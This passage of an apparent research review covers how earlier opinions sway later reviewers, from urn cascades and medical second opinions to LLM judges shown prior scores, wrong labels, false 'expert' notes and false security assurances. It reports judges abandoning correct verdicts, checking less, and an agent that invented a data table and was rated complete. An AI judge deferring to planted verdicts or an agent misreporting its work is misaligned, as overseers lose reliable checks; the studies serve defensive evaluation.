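The FDA's records show how committee members voted, but not how they would have voted without hearing one another. Experiments can come closer to showing this because the researchers decide who sees an earlier opinion. The researchers often also know the right answer, so they can tell whether the earlier opinion helped or misled people.

### Guessing the urn

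In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the cascade model into a laboratory game. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and a second urn held one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenters chose an urn by rolling a die out of sight. Six players then took turns. Each looked privately at one ball from the chosen urn, then announced which urn they thought it was. A correct guess earned two dollars.

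Each player's ball points to the right urn two times out of three, so if the first two guesses match, everyone who follows does best to copy them. Players usually did, and cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which one was possible. Copying was normally a good idea because the earlier players were trying to be right. But when the first two players guess from their own draws and agree, they are both wrong one time in five.

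Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the game with different rules for paying players. When a player's pay depended on giving the same answer as the others, substantial cascades formed. When everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was correct, voting in turn could help the group choose well. This is roughly what Dekel and Piccione's theory predicts, since a player who cares about the majority has a reason to reveal a draw that contradicts the earlier votes.

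The urn game is unusually simple because every player knows exactly how reliable everyone else's evidence is, whereas people who judge real questions have to guess.

### More accurate people, less accurate majorities

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt used quiz questions instead of urns. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) describes groups of 10 to 14 people who sat at computers and answered 30 two-choice questions, such as which of two lines was longer or which of two paintings was a Van Gogh. People could see how many earlier players had chosen each answer in only one of the two conditions.

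The main results cover the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. Across eight sessions, these questions produced 200 majority answers in each condition. Of these, 21 were wrong when earlier votes were hidden and 40 were wrong when they were visible. Seven sessions had more wrong majorities when votes were visible, and the eighth had the same number in both conditions.

Yet individual answers became more accurate when people could see the earlier votes, as Frey and van de Rijt had predicted. The same thing happens in the cascade example with the 70% reviewers. People who see earlier votes make fewer mistakes than blind voters, but they tend to make them on the same questions. Blind voters' mistakes fall on different questions, so the rest of the group usually outvotes whoever is wrong.

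The earlier votes in this experiment were real answers and so were usually right. On the other five questions, such as whether Helen of Troy was married to Agamemnon or Menelaus, most people were wrong when they answered alone. Seeing earlier votes seemed to help on these questions. Majorities were right 57.5% of the time when people could see earlier votes and 35% when they could not. With only 40 majorities in each condition, that gap could be due to chance, but a later online experiment with groups of 100 found a similar one, 30% against 9%. Online groups of 15 showed almost no difference.

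On a question like this, adding blind voters makes the majority more likely to choose the popular wrong answer. But when votes are visible, a few correct early answers can lead later voters to follow them. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that those early answers may also have prompted later players to look at the question differently.

According to EUI, the longer series of voters in the groups of 100 corrected early mistakes on easy questions, because enough later players trusted their own judgment. On difficult questions, a wrong early majority was still in place after 100 people had voted.

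People followed the earlier votes closely. In the laboratory, when the share of earlier players who had chosen the right answer rose by 20 percentage points, the odds that the next player would choose it roughly doubled. In the online groups of 100, earlier votes had more influence in the second half of the sequence than in the first. Later players treated a large count as strong evidence, even though many of the people counted had been following others.

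Frey and van de Rijt also varied how they paid people in some online groups. People who earned money only for their own correct answers followed earlier votes less than people whose pay also depended on the group. Dekel and Piccione's theory suggests the opposite, but voting as it recommends takes some understanding of how majorities work, and people who want to help the group may think they should join its majority.

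### A peer-review trial that found no herding

The players in these experiments could not give reasons. In a discussion, the first speaker offers an argument as well as a verdict, and several older studies suggested that groups tend to follow the first speaker. In the late 1980s, the psychologist James Davis and colleagues found that the order of a straw poll could change how mock jurors voted.

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with some of the older evidence. In a 1987 study, the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' earlier opinions. But the first speakers had volunteered, and they may have been more forceful people who would have dominated the discussion whenever they spoke. Researchers in a 1992 experiment chose some of the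 first speakers at random, and those speakers had much less influence. However, the groups knew the choice was random, so they may not have treated the first speaker as a leader.

Stelmakh and colleagues therefore arranged for different people to speak first without telling anyone. They ran their trial during the reviewing for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers first write a review and score the paper from 1 to 6 without seeing anyone else's opinion. The paper's authors reply, and the reviewers read one another's reviews and discuss the paper. They can change their scores during the discussion. Senior researchers then decide whether to accept the paper.

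The trial covered 1,544 papers that looked close to the borderline and had divided their reviewers. For 755 of them, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they did the reverse. Inviting both reviewers each time kept the mix of participants about the same, so only the order differed.

Most reviewers who received the first request complied. The most positive reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.122), and herding toward the first speaker's opinion should have made the first group's acceptance rate higher than the second's.

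The confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points in favour of a negative opener to 1 point in favour of a positive one. The requests changed who spoke first for only about 44% of papers, so the effect of the opener could be a little over twice the effect of the request. Even then, a positive opener would have an advantage of at most about two percentage points.

The reviewers did influence one another. After the discussion, the spread of scores on a typical paper fell by about a fifth in both groups. The openers moved towards the average, with positive ones lowering their scores slightly and negative ones raising theirs. But the average score of all the reviewers hardly changed, whether a positive or a negative reviewer had opened.

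Two features of conference reviewing could explain why the order made so little difference. First, every reviewer had already submitted a score and written reasons for it. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed much less often when they had written down their own answer, and a signed review is a firmer commitment than a written answer. Second, everyone could read all the reviews before the discussion began, so the opener's verdict was not new information.

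The trial cannot show which of these mattered more, because every paper in it had both. Another experiment could separate them by having reviewers write their own reviews but hiding everyone else's until the discussion opens. If the opener then had a strong influence, commitment to a written review would not explain what protected the discussions in this trial. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that reviewing a paper demands careful analysis and may leave less room for mental shortcuts than the toy problems in older experiments.

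The agreement reached in these discussions is also hard to interpret, since nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of hospital care. Discussion brought the two doctors in each pair closer to each other, but not to other pairs who had reviewed the same care. If discussion had led the doctors towards the right answer, the pairs should have converged too.

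### Pathologists who see a first diagnosis

A second reader of a medical sample resembles a later reviewer in a chain more closely, because there is no discussion and often only one earlier opinion. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) studied doctors who diagnose skin diseases from biopsies in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*. The samples contained growths of pigment cells, which range from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The researchers sorted diagnoses into five classes of severity.

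In the first phase of the trial, 149 doctors each diagnosed 18 biopsies without seeing an earlier opinion. At least a year later, when they were unlikely to remember the samples, they diagnosed the same 18 again, but for a random subset they also saw another specialist's diagnosis. The researchers used genuine diagnoses but always picked one that was either more severe or less severe than the doctor's own first-phase diagnosis. For the remaining cases, according to UCLA Health, they told the doctors that no earlier diagnosis was available.

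Those remaining cases matter because doctors often change their minds about a difficult biopsy without any prompting. Elmore and colleagues found that doctors who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to make their own diagnosis more severe as doctors who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs less severe (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if 20% of diagnoses would have become more severe anyway, a more severe first opinion would raise this to about 30%.

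Some of these changes were improvements and others were mistakes. If a doctor's original diagnosis was right, the one they saw later had to be wrong, because the researchers always chose a different class. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports a relative risk of 1.96 when the doctor had been right the first time and 1.46 when the doctor had been wrong. This gap may come from different starting rates rather than from wrong opinions being more persuasive. Doctors probably abandon a correct diagnosis less often on their own, and the same increase produces a higher relative risk when the starting rate is lower. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% doubles the risk, while a bigger rise from 30% to 44% multiplies it by less than 1.5.

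A doctor who wrongly changes a diagnosis to a more severe one may put the patient through unnecessary treatment, and a wrong change to a less severe one may leave a cancer untreated.

The trial shows that a conflicting opinion strongly influences doctors, but not whether they would be more accurate overall without first opinions. Every diagnosis the researchers showed contradicted the doctor's own, whereas many first opinions in ordinary practice would agree with it and change nothing. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to show second readers the usual mix of first diagnoses and compare their accuracy with that of readers who see none.

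The doctors seemed unaware of the influence. In a survey before the study, 85% said they preferred to see the first diagnosis before giving a second opinion, and none said it influenced them greatly (Healio, 2022). Even those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all were influenced in much the same way as the others. The inspectors who double-checked circuit boards after a robot also rated their own effort as high, although they missed more defects. A reviewer's claim to have ignored an earlier verdict is therefore weak evidence that they did.

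These doctors had no particular reason to please the specialist whose diagnosis they saw. Outside an experiment, a second reader may know the first one personally. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review of research on cancer patients who seek another opinion, describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists. It reports that they avoided mentioning minor disagreements with the first doctor, to protect their relationship with that colleague. The specialists may have formed their opinions independently, but they did not tell patients everything they thought.

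Hiding the first diagnosis prevents both problems, but some biopsies remain hard to classify. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of combining the opinions of up to three doctors, who had judged 240 skin samples without seeing one another's diagnoses. Errors were lowest when all the reviewers were specialists and every sample had a second opinion. Even this strategy did not reduce errors by much, and none of the strategies greatly improved the diagnosis of early melanomas. If most specialists would mistake a sample for harmless, a second specialist is likely to do the same, even without seeing the first diagnosis.

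### Radiologists who see AI advice first or last

The earlier opinion can also come from software. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which runs pet healthcare services. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher.

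Eleven radiologists saw the AI's advice together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing the advice and could change those answers afterwards. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience and previous work labelling images for AI.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the advice from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered once before seeing the advice. The difference (p = 0.07) met the researchers' significance threshold of 0.1 but not the usual 0.05.

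Findings just above and just below the 60% line provide a better test. The AI's evidence for a finding rated at 58% is nearly the same as for one rated at 62%, but only the second gets a red triangle next to its name. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start marked 48% of the findings just above the line and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. Those who had answered before seeing it marked 40% and 25%, a jump of 15 points. Since this group hardly changed any answers after seeing the flags, most of its jump must come from differences in the images. The flag alone therefore seems to have added about 13 points.

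Whether this helped depended on whether the AI was right. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable:

| | Saw the AI's advice from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With these figures, showing the advice from the start improves overall results as long as the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The AI was right on 94% of all 33 findings and, as expected, the first group was slightly more accurate overall (91% against 90%). But someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes should be judged on the second row, where the advice made results worse. The group was small, and chance could explain a four-point gap.

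Accuracy is also a generous measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The AI did better than the radiologists mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. By the reference standard, 52% of its flags were correct, compared with 42% of the first group's and 39% of the second group's.

Radiologists who saw the advice from the start also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the other group. Their agreement partly reflects the AI's influence on each of them, so an employer can't treat all of it as independent evidence of better diagnosis.

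Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow people down, but both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average. This could be because times varied widely between radiologists, or because those who saw the advice from the start spent time thinking about it.

Earlier experiments on the same question gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three, all of which used members of the public instead of experts. In one, people's final predictions were slightly better when they were asked for a prediction before seeing the computer's. Another found no difference. In the third, people who had answered first relied less on wrong advice.

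### Comments from an earlier code reviewer

An earlier opinion can also affect what a reviewer notices without giving them a conclusion to adopt. In a 2020 experiment by the software researcher Davide Spadini and colleagues, 85 developers reviewed a code change. Some of them could see an earlier reviewer's comment that correctly pointed out a bug. Those developers were more likely to find another bug of the same type, but only when it was a type that reviewers do not normally look for. Seeing the comment did not make them worse at finding other types.

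This result is encouraging for tools that post their findings where the next reviewer will read them. But the comment in the experiment identified a bug, which gave developers something more to look for. The note in the payment example said that the retry logic looked correct, which gives the larger model a reason to stop looking. Spadini's experiment did not test reassuring notes like this one, or comments that were wrong.

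### Why some effects are large and others small

| Experiment | Earlier opinion | Was it right? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Holt | Honest guesses from earlier players | Usually | Cascades in 87 of 122 possible rounds |
| Frey and van de Rijt, easier questions | Running count of real votes | Usually | Wrong majorities rose from 21 to 40 out of 200 |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | A very positive or very negative opener | Unknown | No significant effect on acceptance |
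| Elmore and colleagues | A genuine diagnosis that contradicted the doctor's own | Sometimes | Shifts 1.38 to 1.52 times as likely |
| Fogliato and colleagues | AI flags, from the start or after a first answer | About half of the flags | Flagged findings marked 71% or 65% of the time |
| Spadini and colleagues | A comment identifying a bug | Yes | More bugs found of an unusual type |

These effect sizes cannot be compared directly. Elmore and colleagues chose only cases of disagreement, the only ones where an earlier opinion can change anything. Fogliato and colleagues counted every flagged finding, including many that the radiologists would have marked anyway.

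Still, the effect was smallest among the conference reviewers and the radiologists who answered first, all of whom had just committed to a judgment of their own. Those radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice. The skin specialists had also made their own diagnoses, but a year or more earlier, and had presumably forgotten them. This suggests that people's own judgment protects them from being influenced only if it is still fresh, or in front of them, when they see someone else's. But this is far from proven, because the studies covered different professions and tasks.

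An earlier opinion also has more influence when the question is hard. In Frey and van de Rijt's groups of 100, early mistakes lasted only on hard questions. On findings that experts often disagree about, the veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's advice from the start marked 73% of the findings it flagged, while the others marked 64%. On the remaining findings, the gap was close to zero. According to the University of Washington, Kathleen Kerr, one of the researchers on the skin biopsy trial, thought its effect was large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. People have good reason to rely on others when their own evidence is weak, but the earlier reviewer is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

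Higher stakes may reduce the influence of an earlier opinion. On findings that would need urgent care, the two groups of radiologists marked nearly the same share of flagged findings, 67% and 65%. On less serious ones, the shares were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have examined the dangerous findings closely enough to form their own view regardless of the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues decided on this comparison only after seeing their results, so the finding needs to be tested again.

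Committing to an answer first can make people stick with a wrong answer as well as a right one. When radiologists who had answered first disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer only about 5% of the time. Keeping their answer was probably sensible in some cases, since about half of the AI's flags were wrong, and a flag is less likely to be right when a radiologist has already looked and found nothing. But these radiologists were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed, even though disagreement between two independent readers is a useful sign that a case needs another look.

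## Experiments in which an AI judge sees an earlier verdict

Unlike the doctors in the skin biopsy trial, a language model starts each call with no memory of the last one. Researchers can therefore give it the same text thousands of times and change only whether an earlier verdict appears beside it. They can also invent the verdict, so they know whether the model should give it any weight.

### A random score in the prompt

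Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. GPT-5.2 wrote them all, with instructions to be competent but not exceptional. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. The prompt came in three versions:

1. The first contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
2. The second also told the judge that the text was a revision.
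3. The third added an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The prior score was always a fail because, in the kind of pipeline the researchers had in mind, texts that pass do not come back for another review.

Eight models judged every text 100 times with each version at each of four settings for output randomness. Of the 192,000 calls, about 185,000 returned a usable score.

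Between the first version and the third, the average score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.71 points and the average from GPT-4.1 by 0.41. The averages from three other models fell by about a quarter of a point. Those from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B fell by less than a tenth, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. It fell by 6 points even with Gemma, because a small drop in score can make a text near the pass mark fail.

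On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 usually gave a 5 when it saw no prior score, and a score starting with 4 when it saw a prior score of 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. Nobody told the judges that the prior scores were random, so marking texts down could have been a reasonable use of evidence, but then a prior score of 1 should have counted against the piece more than a 3.9 did. On one of the summaries, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27.

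The third version differs from the second in the score and also adds an attempt number. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating their effects would require another prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place. They also point out that they used only one text per task and only failing scores. Their experiment therefore does not show whether a high earlier score makes a judge more lenient, which is the danger in the payment example.

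### Wrong labels on real messages

The same researchers then used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older AI classifier had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 re-judged the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabeled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it could not see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it could. It chose the same wrong label as the classifier on 66% of the messages without seeing that label and on 82% when it could see it, so most of its agreement with the classifier's mistakes did not come from seeing them.

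For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had judged 167 of them correctly on its own, but it gave 17 of those 167 (10.2%) the wrong label it had been shown. These results come from one model and one company's data.

### Earlier verdicts on code

The random scores had the least effect in code review, where they lowered the judge's scores by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 in the other three categories. This would be good news for chains like the payment example, but the code review average comes from five texts.

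Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found much larger effects with a harder question. They gave eight models 435 functions with a known security flaw and 435 without one. The prompt said an automated security analysis had marked the code either SAFE or VULNERABLE. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed functions when the label was VULNERABLE than when it was SAFE. The gap was 41 points for Llama 3.3 and 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

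GPT-5.2 moved against the label, and its detection rate was 9 points lower when the label was VULNERABLE. Mistral Small 3 also moved against the label, but it followed the earlier result when the prompt instead said whether the code had passed its pre-merge checks. Developers therefore cannot assume that every model will move towards an earlier verdict it is shown.

False alarms rose almost exactly as much as correct detections, so the models had not become better at finding flaws. Half of the functions in the sample were flawed, and only about half of those that a model flagged were flawed, whatever the label. The models could barely tell good code from bad, so the label mostly changed how readily they flagged code.

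This may explain why the two studies disagree about code. People also lean on earlier opinions more when a question is hard. Among the functions, the label had a larger effect on flaws that a reviewer can find only by following what the program does over time, such as charging a card twice after a timeout, than on flaws with a recognisable pattern (20 points on average, compared with 13). Shahriar and colleagues also limited explanations to ten words, which may have left the models little room to reason.

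### Judges that check the facts and still defer

A judge that can test the work directly should need an earlier verdict less. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four judges that could run code, query databases and open files before deciding whether another AI agent had completed a task. They used nearly 1,000 finished tasks, each with an automatic check that established the right answer.

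Each judge first gave a verdict, then judged the task again, this time with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
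| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 71% | 63% |

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge counted the rows, checked several records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It still marked the work as failed, with a confidence of 0.70, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

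Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the overturned verdicts. In 75% of the cases from Opus and 67% of those from Sonnet, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The other two judges more often made up evidence or stopped looking too early.

An earlier approval can reduce an AI judge's effort, though this was not the most common failure. One judge had to assess an agent's analysis of a company database with about 300,000 employees. Without an earlier approval, the judge made 30 tool calls and discovered that the agent had invented a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. When a note said that the work was complete, the judge made 11 calls, never queried the real tables, and rated the work 95% complete.

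The note's effect also depended on its wording and the source it cited. The researchers showed Sonnet a note claiming that a failed attempt contained every type of error, then asked which types the attempt contained. Sonnet added 80% of the error types it had previously left out when the note cited a domain expert, and 38% when the note cited an earlier LLM judge. In a separate comparison, the word "definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly". Across the four judges, a remark from a confident expert overturned 26% of correct verdicts, while one from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still overturned 8%.

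### False reassurance and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested language models with reassuring notes like the one in the payment example, which Spadini's experiment with human developers did not include. They built a program that writes notes about risky operations in code, such as which checks protect an access to memory. They then replaced the true notes on flawed functions with a false assurance that the missing check was there, and those on repaired functions with a false alarm that the new check was missing. A model could disprove either claim by reading the code it was given.

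A DeepSeek model running without extended reasoning found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms, however, improved its accuracy on the repaired functions, of which it correctly cleared 79%, compared with 67% with true notes. Judging by its answers, the difference may be because the model usually went to the line in question and found the check after an alarm, but more often repeated the claim and moved on after an assurance.

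Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models from four companies. False assurances lowered detection by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 13 to 14 points for two versions of Qwen3.7. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model in the study.

The models seem able to detect false assurances but often do not check them. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model directly whether each claim was true, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

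*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in judges that see worked examples before they start. The judges became more lenient when most of the examples ended in acceptance, but not stricter when most ended in rejection. The paper suggests this is because the judges already leaned towards acceptance.

But Brown and colleagues found the reverse on four of their five sets of tasks, where a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. One possible reason is that their note told the judge only that some requirements were unmet. A judge can refute a complaint about a particular line by reading that line, but has to check every requirement to refute a vague one. If so, an earlier reviewer's rejection is safer to pass on when the reviewer has specified exactly what is wrong.

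### Verdicts on other cases

A judge may also see earlier verdicts on different items. Companies sometimes run many items through one conversation because this is cheaper than starting a new one each time, so the model sees its own earlier answers as it judges each new item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on whether code was ready for use, whether online comments were acceptable and whether meals were healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier answers. Some conversations were skewed, with nine in ten of the earlier answers the same.

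A run of similar answers shifted the model's next answer in the same direction by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large on items that the model answered inconsistently when shown them alone, and it was largest for code. Five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty. A run of "no" answers shifted the next answer about one and a half times as much as a run of "yes" answers. About 7% of the replies were too unclear to classify, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

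*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system assessed reviewers' comments on scientific papers, several in each conversation. Once the system had decided that a reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, it dismissed every later comment from that reviewer, giving almost the same reason each time.

Some systems deliberately show a model past cases to keep its decisions consistent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated the effect of the facts in those cases from the effect of the recorded decisions. They wrote 65 refund and claim requests under nine real companies' and agencies' policies, choosing ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each request then came with three past cases that were near-copies of it,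 with a few details changed so that the policy clearly supported either approval or denial. The table gives the share of requests that DeepSeek approved:

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past facts supported approval | Past facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 42 points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, as the model was stricter when those cases deserved approval. For example, one customer wanted a refund for a video game after playing for three hours, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. That request may have looked worse compared with those of three customers who had all played for less than two hours.

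The facts lowered approvals by about as much on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so this strictness did not only correct overly generous decisions. Even correctly labelled past cases changed the results. DeepSeek approved 55% of the requests when it saw no past cases, 44% when it saw correct approvals, and 29% when it saw correct denials.

When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9 points, and the interval for that estimate included zero. The risk is therefore greatest when a chain reviews a slightly revised version of something it has already judged.

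### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the earlier verdict, or to make it reason through the criteria before it answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both with GPT-4.1 on one summary:

| Instruction | Score without prior score | Score with prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
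| Ignore earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's score only when it saw no prior score, so the difference between scores given with and without one grew. The warning raised scores in both cases and left the difference about the same. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, so a 1 and a 3.9 had the same effect, but seeing any prior score still lowered the judge's score.

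The warning worked better on the compliance messages that the old classifier had labeled correctly. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was right 74.4% of the time whether or not it saw a wrong label, and 4.3% of its correct judgments switched to that label, compared with 10.2% without the warning. With step-by-step reasoning, 13.4% switched, though the sample is too small to show that reasoning increased switching.

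Kapetanovic and colleagues do not explain why the warning helped in one task and not the other. Perhaps the earlier verdict still had a slight influence after the warning, enough to lower a score by half a point but rarely enough to change a category. The comparison included only one summary, so the difference could also be peculiar to that text.

Both instructions look better when measured by the errors corrected than by the size of the influence. When GPT-4.1 could see the classifier's wrong label, it corrected 22.5% of the misclassified messages with either instruction. That is twice as many as without an instruction, and about as many as it corrected with neither an instruction nor a visible label. But when the label was hidden, it corrected 30% with the warning and 37% with step-by-step reasoning.

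Reasoning may not remove the influence, partly because the model has already read the verdict when it begins to reason and can build an argument towards it. The written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what influenced the judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred texts labelled as human work to the same kind of texts labelled as AI work. Their explanations almost never mentioned the label, so its influence was harder to detect than that of the expert to whom a judge openly deferred.

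The built-in thinking mode in newer models also helps only partly. In a smaller test by Yao and colleagues, thinking reduced the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 55 points to 38. It also made the model much stricter. When the model saw no past cases, its approvals fell from 54% to 25%, so many of the requests may no longer have been close calls.

A warning can also make a judge ignore good advice. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, false notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. At these rates, the warning improves accuracy only if the earlier reviewer is wrong in more than about 58% of disagreements. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to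 counter, so it might work less well elsewhere.

Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify. When the assurances were false, this raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions they used to choose between prompts. On new functions, the gain was 7 points and could have been chance.

A separate call that checked each claim against the code and then showed the judge which claims had failed worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for a Qwen model was half as large and not statistically significant. Having the model judge the code once before it saw any notes, as the second group of radiologists had done, gave little protection against false assurances.

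### When an earlier verdict helps

The experiments with false verdicts show how much harm a bad reviewer can do, but most reviewers are worth listening to sometimes. In Brown and colleagues' main test, the note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge was wrong, about a quarter of the time. Each of the four judges followed the note more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

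The rates in their table suggest that showing Opus a contrary verdict would improve its accuracy if that verdict were right in more than about 37% of disagreements. For Sonnet, the threshold is about 25%. This assumes that the judges would follow a real reviewer's verdict as often as they followed the note.

In about a third of the corrections, the judge checked something new. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film director's published list of favourites included a particular film. The web page with the list was blocked, and without a note the judge assumed that the claim was plausible. When given a note saying that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy and saw that the film was not on the list. In the other corrections, the judge either reinterpreted evidence it already had or deferred to a note that happened to be right.

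Accurate notes about code helped much less, probably because the models could already see what the notes described. In Liu and Gao's tests, the notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. They helped measurably only when the model had first judged the code on its own, and even then accuracy rose by only 5 points.

Yao and colleagues also tried 24 requests that one calculation could settle, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek was right 80% of the time when shown the request alone, 94% when also shown correctly decided past cases, and 81% when also shown wrongly decided ones. This suggests that correct decisions helped, but with so few requests the difference between correct and wrong decisions was inconclusive.

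### Which models the results cover

| Study | Models tested | Approximate age of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and five open models | 2024 to 2025 |
| Shahriar and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models | Late 2024 to early 2026 |
| Temkit | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and ten others | 2024 to spring 2026 |
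| Brown and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 to 2026 |
| Liu and Gao | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three versions of Qwen3.7 and five others | Late 2025 to summer 2026 |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 |

Better models are not reliably harder to influence. In Temkit's tests, the effect on GPT-5.2 was half as large as on the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. But of the four judges Brown and colleagues tested, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate without a note and lost the most accuracy with one. Yao and colleagues tested the newest models. On a set of invented policies, recorded decisions moved approvals by about 31 points for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. But Haiku and DeepSeek's Flash models are the smaller versions in their families, so these results may not carry over to the largest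 models of the same generation.

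## Experiments on turn order and herding among AI models

The experiments with invented verdicts tested one judge at a time, and the researchers chose what to show it. In a working review chain, the earlier verdict comes from another model, which may have followed a third model's verdict. Researchers study this kind of influence mostly through multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and answer again.

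### One strong model and two weak ones

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested junior-first order directly. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models took turns for four rounds, and each could read everything the others had written so far. The team's answer was the majority answer in the last round. Each team debated every question twice, once with the stronger model first in each round and once with it last.

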